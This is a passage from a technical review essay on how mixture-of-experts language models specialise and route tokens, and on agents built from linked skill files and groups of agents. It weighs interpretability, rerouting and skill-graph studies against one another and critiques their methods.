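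A large routing weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, since a heavily weighted expert may output very little. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each layer output as a combination of a few features out of about a million. Because the layer output is a weighted sum, the activity of a feature splits exactly among the experts:

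activity of a feature = constant + sum of g_i × (strength of the feature in E_i(x)) over the selected experts

An expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output strength of 5 contributes 1.0 to the feature, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an output strength of 0.4 contributes only 0.2. In layer 30, the highest-weighted expert had 23 per cent of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions.

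In each layer, more than half of the features had exactly one expert that typically supplied at least a fifth of their activity. Every expert played this role for some features, and the ten that played it most often accounted for at most 30 per cent of such cases. A few experts can therefore supply most of one feature's activity without supplying most of the activity across all features.

### What the work of one expert has in common

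In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe every expert in 14 layers of three models. It based each description on the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the residual stream. A second language model then used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated an expert from passages that activated others, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues patent documents. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

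The researchers tested 30 of the OLMoE descriptions on new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the matching expert should respond to the word "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this mainly shows that the descriptions predicted when the router would select an expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected a given expert 20 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for an average expert on any token.

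Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe experts as much less unified. For each expert in a layer, they found the 20 features that best predict whether the router will select it. They sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled a single domain, its features should all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, roughly a third of the way from random to a single domain. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert handles many unrelated "micro-domains", much as a neuron in superposition represents several features.

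They offer two explanations. The first is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is that training penalises uneven use of the experts, so when a batch of text covers few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts. This is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many topics.

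Zhuo and colleagues found examples of both patterns. They had a language model judge the features that each expert in layer 30 dominates:

| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Another expert in the same layer combines algorithms with exercise and health, the kind of mixture *RouterInterp* describes. The four experts in the table are selected examples from one model, so they don't show how common such clear specialists are.

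The two studies also cover different aspects of an expert. Lasy and colleagues examined what leads the router to select it, while Zhuo and colleagues examined what it adds to the residual stream. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets might receive text about physics, statistics and chemistry, so it would look unspecialised if judged by its inputs, even though its output does the same job each time.

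### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Some of the specialisation may be inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every expert neuron in six models by its activity, its expert's routing weight and the size of its effect on the stream. For each of five kinds of text (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code), they selected the top-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds and 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

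Experts often contain important neurons for several domains, so measuring whole experts makes specialization harder to see. Even so, for an average domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts, depending on the model, held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons important only to that domain. The router also tended to send more of that domain's tokens to those experts. This helps explain why some studies find subject preferences in routing while others find no clear boundaries.

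The researchers also used the scores to choose which neurons to delete. The models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance after losing the quarter of expert neurons with the lowest total importance. When the researchers deleted half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons, the result depended on which half they kept. The model scored 0.6 on HumanEval, a programming test, when they chose the neurons using eleven kinds of text, and 63.4 when they used only the five kinds that involve writing out an answer. Programming therefore depends on particular neurons across many experts, although half of all expert neurons is not a small set.

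An expert's contents can also change while its place in the model stays the same. The ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99 between successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training, compared with 0.94 for neurons. The correlation for neurons from the first version to the last was only 0.34. Zhou and colleagues found large changes among neurons even where routing barely changed, so an expert with stable routing may not keep the same function.

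### How the choice of domain changes the answer

Suppose an expert handles all of a model's Java and none of its web code, and code makes up 10 per cent of both the expert's tokens and the layer's tokens overall. The expert looks like a generalist if a study counts all code as one domain, but highly specialised if the study separates Java from web code.

Herbst and colleagues divided OLMoE's vocabulary into as few as 10 and as many as 5,000 groups, then scored how much each expert's mix of groups differed from the layer average. A score of 0 meant the same mix, and a score near 1 meant almost no overlap. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, which the researchers interpret as evidence for narrow task experts. But splitting a group can only raise this kind of score or leave it unchanged, so some of the increase comes from the finer grouping itself.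 Their comparison with randomly drawn tokens corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

The single-domain prediction in *RouterInterp* has the opposite problem. Because there are about 50 groups of meaning, a subject such as programming could easily fill several, so an expert that handled only programming would appear to cover several domains.

Apparent differences between domains may also be differences in format. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and texts with written-out answers shared on average only 35 per cent of their top neurons, even when the content was similar. Two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent. The main standing-committee experiment took all nine domains from a multiple-choice exam and recorded the routing at the last token of each question. The committee may therefore consist partly of experts for answering multiple-choice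 questions. The standing-committee study includes supplementary results on web text, but its blocking experiment used only the exam.

Zhuo and colleagues had a language model sort the 128 experts of layer 30 into groups without a preset list. It produced eleven groups, including one for the form of text, one for language, and one for names and identifiers. These three groups, which are not subjects, together included 36 experts. Experts on punctuation or document structure would be useful in every subject, so they would look like generalists in any study that sorts text by subject.

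Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in which categories each study uses and which side of the expert it measures. There is good evidence that experts have recognisable functions, but weaker evidence that abilities depend on those experts, because most of these studies describe what experts do without removing them. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates, but leave this for others to test.

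Another approach is to decide in advance what each expert is for. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) aims for modular reasoning with brain-like specialisation. The effect of removing an expert is easier to interpret here, because the designers choose the domains before they see the results. If the model loses ability only in that expert's domain, the result shows that a language model can work with separate modules, though not that ordinary training produces them. If performance drops as much in other domains, the modules depend on one another despite the design.

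### Changing the routes and keeping the experts

*Self-Routing* (2026) reports that, in models based on GPT-2, random routing did substantially worse than a learned router. Taking the routing scores directly from the hidden state, with no router weights to learn, did about as well as the learned router. The choice of route clearly matters during training. However, this comparison isn't quite the rewiring test of the relational view, which changes only the connections and keeps the parts the same, because the experts in each model could adapt to the routing they had.

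Yoon and colleagues came much closer by changing routes in already trained models. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts in the final layer. Keeping everything else fixed, they measured the probability each route gave to the solution's next token. They classed a token as confident if its average probability across the alternative routes was above 90 per cent, ambiguous if it was above 50 and up to 90 per cent, and fragile if it was 50 per cent or less.

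| Tokens | Share of all tokens | How often the default route was best | Probability with default route | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The route made almost no difference for most tokens, but for fragile tokens the best route raised the probability by about 20 percentage points. The gain was similar in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and about 12 points in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that the router gives little useful guidance on the hardest tokens.

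The default route ranked first only 0.8 per cent of the time, which makes the router look worse than it is. If all 33 routes were equally good, the default would rank first 3 per cent of the time and in the top ten 30 per cent of the time. It actually ranked in the top ten 36.7 per cent of the time. The alternatives are random variations on the default, so some are likely to be better and some worse, which can leave the default slightly better than average but almost never the best.

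The 20-point gain has a similar explanation. If the routes' probabilities varied at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would beat the average by about 21 points. The better routes exist, but the researchers already knew which token came next when they identified them. Yoon and colleagues warn that their measure may overstate the room for improvement, because the token in the solution may have been a lucky choice.

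In a more demanding test, the researchers examined whether the router could learn to find better routes in advance. They retrained only the router in the final layer, less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. On new competition problems, the model became slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B also improved. Because the experts had not changed, poor routing must have caused some of the earlier failures. However, when the researchers tested the new router on the original model's solutions, the gap between the default and best routes on fragile tokens had grown from 19.2 to 21.9 points.

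Ordinary training gives the router little chance to discover better routes. After each prediction, training adjusts the router's scores for the experts that ran, based on how their outputs affected the error. An expert that did not run gets no such adjustment, even if it would have made the prediction much better. The penalty for uneven use doesn't correct this, because it depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on whether another expert would have helped with a particular token.

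These results also make the 5 per cent rise in perplexity reported in *MoE Lens* harder to interpret. Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. If the rise came entirely from the hardest 7 per cent of tokens, the model would give each of them only about half the probability it did before. One expert may therefore be enough for most tokens, while several are needed for the few that a solution depends on.

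In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) report larger gains from changing routes in OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. For each new question, their method finds similar questions that the model has answered correctly. One version moves the routing weights towards their average on those questions. If an expert has a weight of 0.1 on the new question and an average of 0.3 on the similar ones, moving halfway gives it 0.2. Another version adjusts the weights until the model does better on the similar questions, then uses the adjusted weights on the new one. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

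| Method | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Default routes | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Default routes, with similar solved questions in the prompt | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| Routes averaged from similar questions | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| Routes adjusted on similar questions | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Routes adjusted using the correct answer | 85.2% | 80.8% |

The experts stay the same in every row, so changing the routes is enough to raise OLMoE's accuracy by 9.3 points. Some of that gain comes from the extra information in the solved questions, so the second row is a fairer baseline than the first. The gain over that baseline is 5.5 points. The last row doesn't reliably show what the experts can do, because adjusting many weights towards a known answer may just push the model to output that answer. A later method, *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), also changes routes while a model is in use and takes the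 averaging version of *C3PO* as its main baseline.

### Better connections or better parts

Changing a route also changes which experts run, so an advocate of the component view can explain these gains as better selection, and argue that choosing more suitable components doesn't make a system relational. An advocate of the relational view can reply that the same experts were available before and after the change, and that the model answered more questions correctly only because tokens reached them differently.

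The component view better explains the main experiment of Yoon and colleagues. They changed routes in the final layer, where an expert's output doesn't go to any other expert, so a better route can only mean a better choice and weighting of separate contributions. They found smaller gains on fragile tokens when they changed routes in the first layer (11.4 points) or a middle layer (12.8 points). A change there also affects what later layers receive, so those gains could depend on connections between experts.

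*C3PO* is harder to classify because it changes several layers at once. In OLMoE, adjusting the last five layers worked best, and on average about two of the top eight experts were new after the adjustment. The new experts could help on their own or because experts in later layers make better use of their output.

Changing the layers separately and together would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a new route in layer 12 raises accuracy by 2 points on its own and a new route in layer 13 raises it by 1 point. If the two together raise it by 3 points, better selection in each layer is enough to explain the gain. If they raise it by 8 points, the experts in the two layers probably work better in combination, as the relational view predicts. Yoon and colleagues do not determine whether the effects of routing in different layers add up, reinforce one another or cancel out.

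Running the same layers in a different order would be a purer form of rewiring, because every layer would still be used. However, layers that have adapted to their neighbours might fail simply because those neighbours have changed.

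## Agents assembled from skill files or from other agents

Rewiring is easier to test in systems assembled from separate parts, such as AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that takes an action, such as running code, and reads the result before acting again. Many agents use skill files, which contain instructions for a kind of task and sometimes scripts. A developer can add or delete a link between two files without changing the model that reads them. In this section, a connection is a written link between skill files, a link between steps within one file, or a channel through which agents affect each other.

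Blumenfeld and Webber (2026), in *AIP*, describe the usual format for skills, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A skill is a folder whose main file contains a name, a short description and instructions, mostly in ordinary prose. The agent loads the instructions only when a task calls for them. It can therefore miss a skill that the task needs but the request doesn't mention. For example, an agent asked to raise a supplier's prices by 20 per cent might find a file on percentage increases but miss the one on opening that supplier's tables.

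In 2026, several research groups proposed recording relations between skills as links, for example that one skill requires another or should come before it. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) starts with files that match the request and follows their links to related files. These links are explicit records that an experimenter can delete, unlike the links in theoretical skill graphs, which are assumptions about what a model has learned.

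### Large libraries and similar skills

If an agent could choose reliably from a complete list of skills, it would have less need for search or links. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The models chose the right skill for a task from artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent up to 20 skills but fell to about 20 per cent at 200. Li fitted the results with this formula:

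accuracy = a / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, a is the accuracy in small libraries, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of a, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 92 and γ is 1.72. With a at about 0.97, the formula gives 90 per cent accuracy for 20 skills, 72 per cent for 50, 45 per cent for 100 and 20 per cent for 200. The fitted curve falls steadily with no sudden break, although Li calls this a phase transition.

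Similarity between skills accounts for much of the loss. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When half of the 20 were close competitors of the others, such as a skill for averages and one for sums, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 per cent. The main experiment can't fully separate similarity from size, because its 200 skills came from only 40 categories, so any library of more than 40 skills included some from the same category. The test with clearly different skills stopped at 20, so it doesn't show whether a large library of distinct skills would also cause mistakes.

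An agent's success with one skill therefore depends on which other skills are in the library, even if no links join them. This modestly supports the relational view, but it concerns choosing a skill, not composing several. Clearer skill descriptions might solve the problem without links. Li's early results also suggest that it helps to choose a category first, then a skill within it.

### Using links to find skills

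Search lets an agent find skills without showing the model the whole library. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) used a working library of 690 skills. Loading the full catalogue took about 46,900 tokens per task, while a search took about 560. Their search tool combines keyword matching with a measure of similarity in meaning.

They then tested whether links between skills could improve on search. For each skill, a small language model examined up to eight skills with similar descriptions and labelled any relations it found, such as "requires" or "feeds into", which produced 1,421 links. Each of the 117 realistic test requests had one correct skill, and both methods could return six candidates. The top six search results included the correct skill for 74.4 per cent of requests, while the top result plus five linked skills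 included it for only 63.2 per cent. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007).

The 63.2 per cent figure comes from using the generated links together with automatic links between similar skills. The automatic links alone scored just as high, and the generated links alone scored 60.7 per cent. Adding the generated links did not improve the score because the language model was given only pairs that the similarity measure had already matched. Of the pairs it linked, 98.6 per cent already had an automatic link, so its links led to almost nothing that search could not reach.

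This is good evidence against links built from a search tool's own similarity measure, but weaker evidence against links in general. The test also counts only one skill as correct for each request. If a link brought in a necessary prerequisite and pushed the correct skill off the list, that would count as a failure, even though links are mainly meant to find prerequisites.

Links from other sources may work better. According to Kolluru and Sportsman, *Graph-of-Skills* takes its links from dependencies in the skill packages. It reports an advantage in libraries of more than a few hundred skills, up to 2,000. But in its library of 200 skills, 59 had no links. *CaSKG* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is deciding which links should influence the search, not building a larger graph.

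*SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) links skills by comparing what each one does and what it needs. It can therefore link a skill for cooling an object to one for picking it up, although their descriptions have little in common. There are five types of link: one skill depends on another, is a narrower version of it, works well with it, duplicates it or conflicts with it. The agent sees search matches, linked skills and conflicts separately, and can add or change links after a task.

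On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the MiniMax-M2.7 model completed 94 of 140 tasks (67.1 per cent) with SkillDAG and 74 (52.9 per cent) with *Graph-of-Skills*. Most of this gain did not depend on SkillDAG's typed links, because the model completed 87 tasks with the links switched off. It completed 89 with fixed links and 94 when it could also edit them. The combined gain of seven tasks from adding and editing links is small enough to be chance.

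When searching a library of 1,000 skills for coding tasks, SkillDAG also placed the correct skills among its top five results more often than *Graph-of-Skills* did (78.2 against 65.5 per cent). Bai and colleagues attribute this to SkillDAG ranking skills directly by similarity, without following links. In both comparisons, then, most of the measured improvement did not come from the links.

### Using links to combine skills

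Links may be more useful after an agent has found the right skills. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns a few retrieved skills into a graph of the steps in a plan. A link joins two steps if the first produces data or a condition that the second needs, or if one should simply come before the other. The agent checks each step's conditions before and after running it. If a step fails, it tries to repair that part of the plan and keeps the completed steps that the failure doesn't affect.

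The table gives scores out of 100 for the DeepSeek V3.2 model on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| All skills, without selection | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| Selected skills, without links | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| Full system, with a plain sequence instead of a graph | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| Full system | 80.6 | 84.9 |

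Selecting a few skills instead of supplying all of them added about 8 points on each benchmark. Arranging them in a graph instead of a plain sequence added 3 to 4 more, with the same model and skill library. Finding the right skills therefore mattered about twice as much as linking them, but the gain from linking is the best evidence here that links help an agent combine skills.

Some of the gain from linking skills may come from better recovery after mistakes, since repairs also use the graph. The gap between selected skills without links and the full system also does not reliably measure the value of links. Xia and colleagues say the methods differ only in how they organise and execute skills, but in their breakdown, 1.6 of the 5.7 points on ALFWorld come from using past experience.

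GraSP's lead over ExpeL, a method that learns general lessons from past attempts, grew from about 6 per cent on short tasks to 18 per cent on long ones. This is consistent with links helping with composition, because longer tasks have more dependencies. Repairs could also explain the growth, because longer tasks offer more chances for a repair to save the attempt.

Blumenfeld and Webber's Agent Instruction Protocol (AIP) links the steps within a single skill by turning its prose instructions into a graph, where each step has stated inputs and outputs. For example, a skill for finding planets around other stars has steps for loading data, choosing a search method, running the search and checking the result. Converting human-written skills to this form raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 53 to 67 per cent across 27 tasks with five attempts each.

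The conversion also replaced some prose steps with ready-made scripts. Some of the largest gains came from skills that had previously left the agent to write the code itself, so better components could explain much of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the links, researchers would have to give the agent the same scripts without the graph. Both authors work at Neo4j, which makes graph databases, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

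In an early trial of AIP, performance depended heavily on the quality of the individual skills. The solver passed 0 of 15 attempts with skills that an AI agent wrote from the task instructions alone, compared with 11 of 15 with human-written skills. Blumenfeld and Webber traced the failures to incorrect methods in the scripts, which a clear graph of steps could not correct.

Kolluru and Sportsman calculate when following links should beat repeated searches on a task that needs n skills in order:

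chance of success with repeated search = p^n

chance of success with links = p × q^(n−1)

Following links works better than repeated search if a link is more likely to lead to the right next skill than a search is to find it. The search tool finds the right skill about 73.5 per cent of the time, counting any correct result in the top five. In a small audit of three types of link that depend on direction, 67 to 83 per cent of the links were at least plausible. At these rates, repeated search would succeed on 29 per cent of tasks that need four skills, and following links would succeed on between 22 and 42 per cent. The data therefore can't show which method is better at ordering skills.

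In 8.5 per cent of the linked pairs, the links contradicted each other about which skill came first. An agent that follows a reversed link could fail even if every file it loads is correct, as with the reversed steps in the price example.

### Synergy in a group of agents

Groups of agents are also assembled systems. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests them with a guessing game that keeps connections between agents to a minimum. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the sum of their guesses has to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

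Suppose the target is 63. If all ten agents guess the same number, their guesses can add up to 60 or 70 but never 63. To reach 63, they have to make different guesses, such as seven guesses of 6 and three of 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The prompts in the first condition gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. However, differences in behavior between agents were more consistent when the agents had personas, and more consistent still when they also had the extra instruction.

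Riedl then measured the synergy and redundancy in the information that each pair of agents' current guesses contained about their next ones. Neither measure alone predicted whether a group succeeded, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each one-unit increase in redundancy on the regression's scale multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by 1.27. Riedl concludes that groups do best when their agents share a goal and contribute to it in different ways.

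This result supports the joint-information reading of the relational view, but it doesn't show that synergy causes success. The experiment randomised the prompts, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, which developed during the same game as the group's performance. Riedl adjusted for this statistically but acknowledges that the effects are hard to separate. The estimated effect of the third prompt on success through increased synergy was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

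The evidence for synergy in these groups also depends on pooling their results. In one test, the pooled results were highly significant, but only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the 5 per cent significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. In both conditions with personas, three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error no better than those of the best pair among them.

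### Groups and single agents with equal computing

Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent. Such comparisons can be misleading because a group usually does more computing than one agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and several kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. They tested three model families on questions that require several facts in sequence. Single agents matched or beat the groups in most cases.

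*PACE* (2026) summarises results comparing a single agent with groups whose agents debate an answer. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, debate scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the single agent, but the budget was too small for either to finish reasoning. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing information can't add to what it reveals about something else. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the summary can't reveal more about the answer than the document did, and it may reveal less. A single agent that makes perfect use of the document therefore has at least as much information as the group. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that groups become competitive when a single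 agent would overlook something.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It compared groups of agents with a single agent that answers repeatedly and takes the most common answer. With similar compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than the single agent, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. The mixture-of-agents setups also varied which models took part, so some of that gain may come from adding a model with different strengths. The two studies used different tasks and different single-agent baselines, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

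Li instead turned groups of three or four agents into instructions for one. A group with separate agents for planning, solving and checking became a single prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to do all three in order. Accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent on mathematical word problems and rose from 84 to 88 per cent on questions that need several facts. The single agent used about 54 per cent fewer tokens on average across those tasks and a coding test. This suggests separate agents were unnecessary for these tasks, but it doesn't show that arrangement was unimportant, because the prompt kept the roles and their order. According to Li, the conversion can't reproduce groups whose agents have private information, work independently in parallel or run on different models.

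### Why these results don't locate abilities inside the model

A skill file is part of the agent but not a component of the model. The model has to read the file, follow its links, keep track of intermediate results and carry out the steps. It might do this with a few attention heads or with thousands of parts in many layers. Deleting a link between files could cause the same drop in performance either way, so that experiment can't show which is true.

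The effect of a link also depends on the model using it. On ALFWorld, SkillDAG beat *Graph-of-Skills* by 14 points with MiniMax-M2.7, but the two tied at 93.6 per cent with the stronger gpt-5.2-codex. That model reached 89.3 per cent with the whole library in its prompt, leaving little room for improvement. It may also have inferred how the skills fit together. If so, the task still depended on connections between skills, but deleting links from the library would not remove them because the model supplied them.

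The same is true of groups of agents. In Riedl's game, larger models such as Llama-3.1-70B did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed with the same rules and feedback. The difference came from the model, because the agents were connected in the same way each time.

An assembled agent is also closer than a trained network to what Wimsatt calls a composed system, so it may tolerate changes to its files even if similar changes to a network's layers would ruin the network. The poor results for Kolluru and Sportsman's links are not evidence against the importance of connections inside a model, because those links mostly repeated information the search tool already had.

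Researchers could connect the two levels by giving a model the same two skill files with and without a link, then tracing how the first skill's result reaches the second inside the model. If the link helped the model succeed, blocking that pathway should remove the gain but leave the model able to use each file separately.
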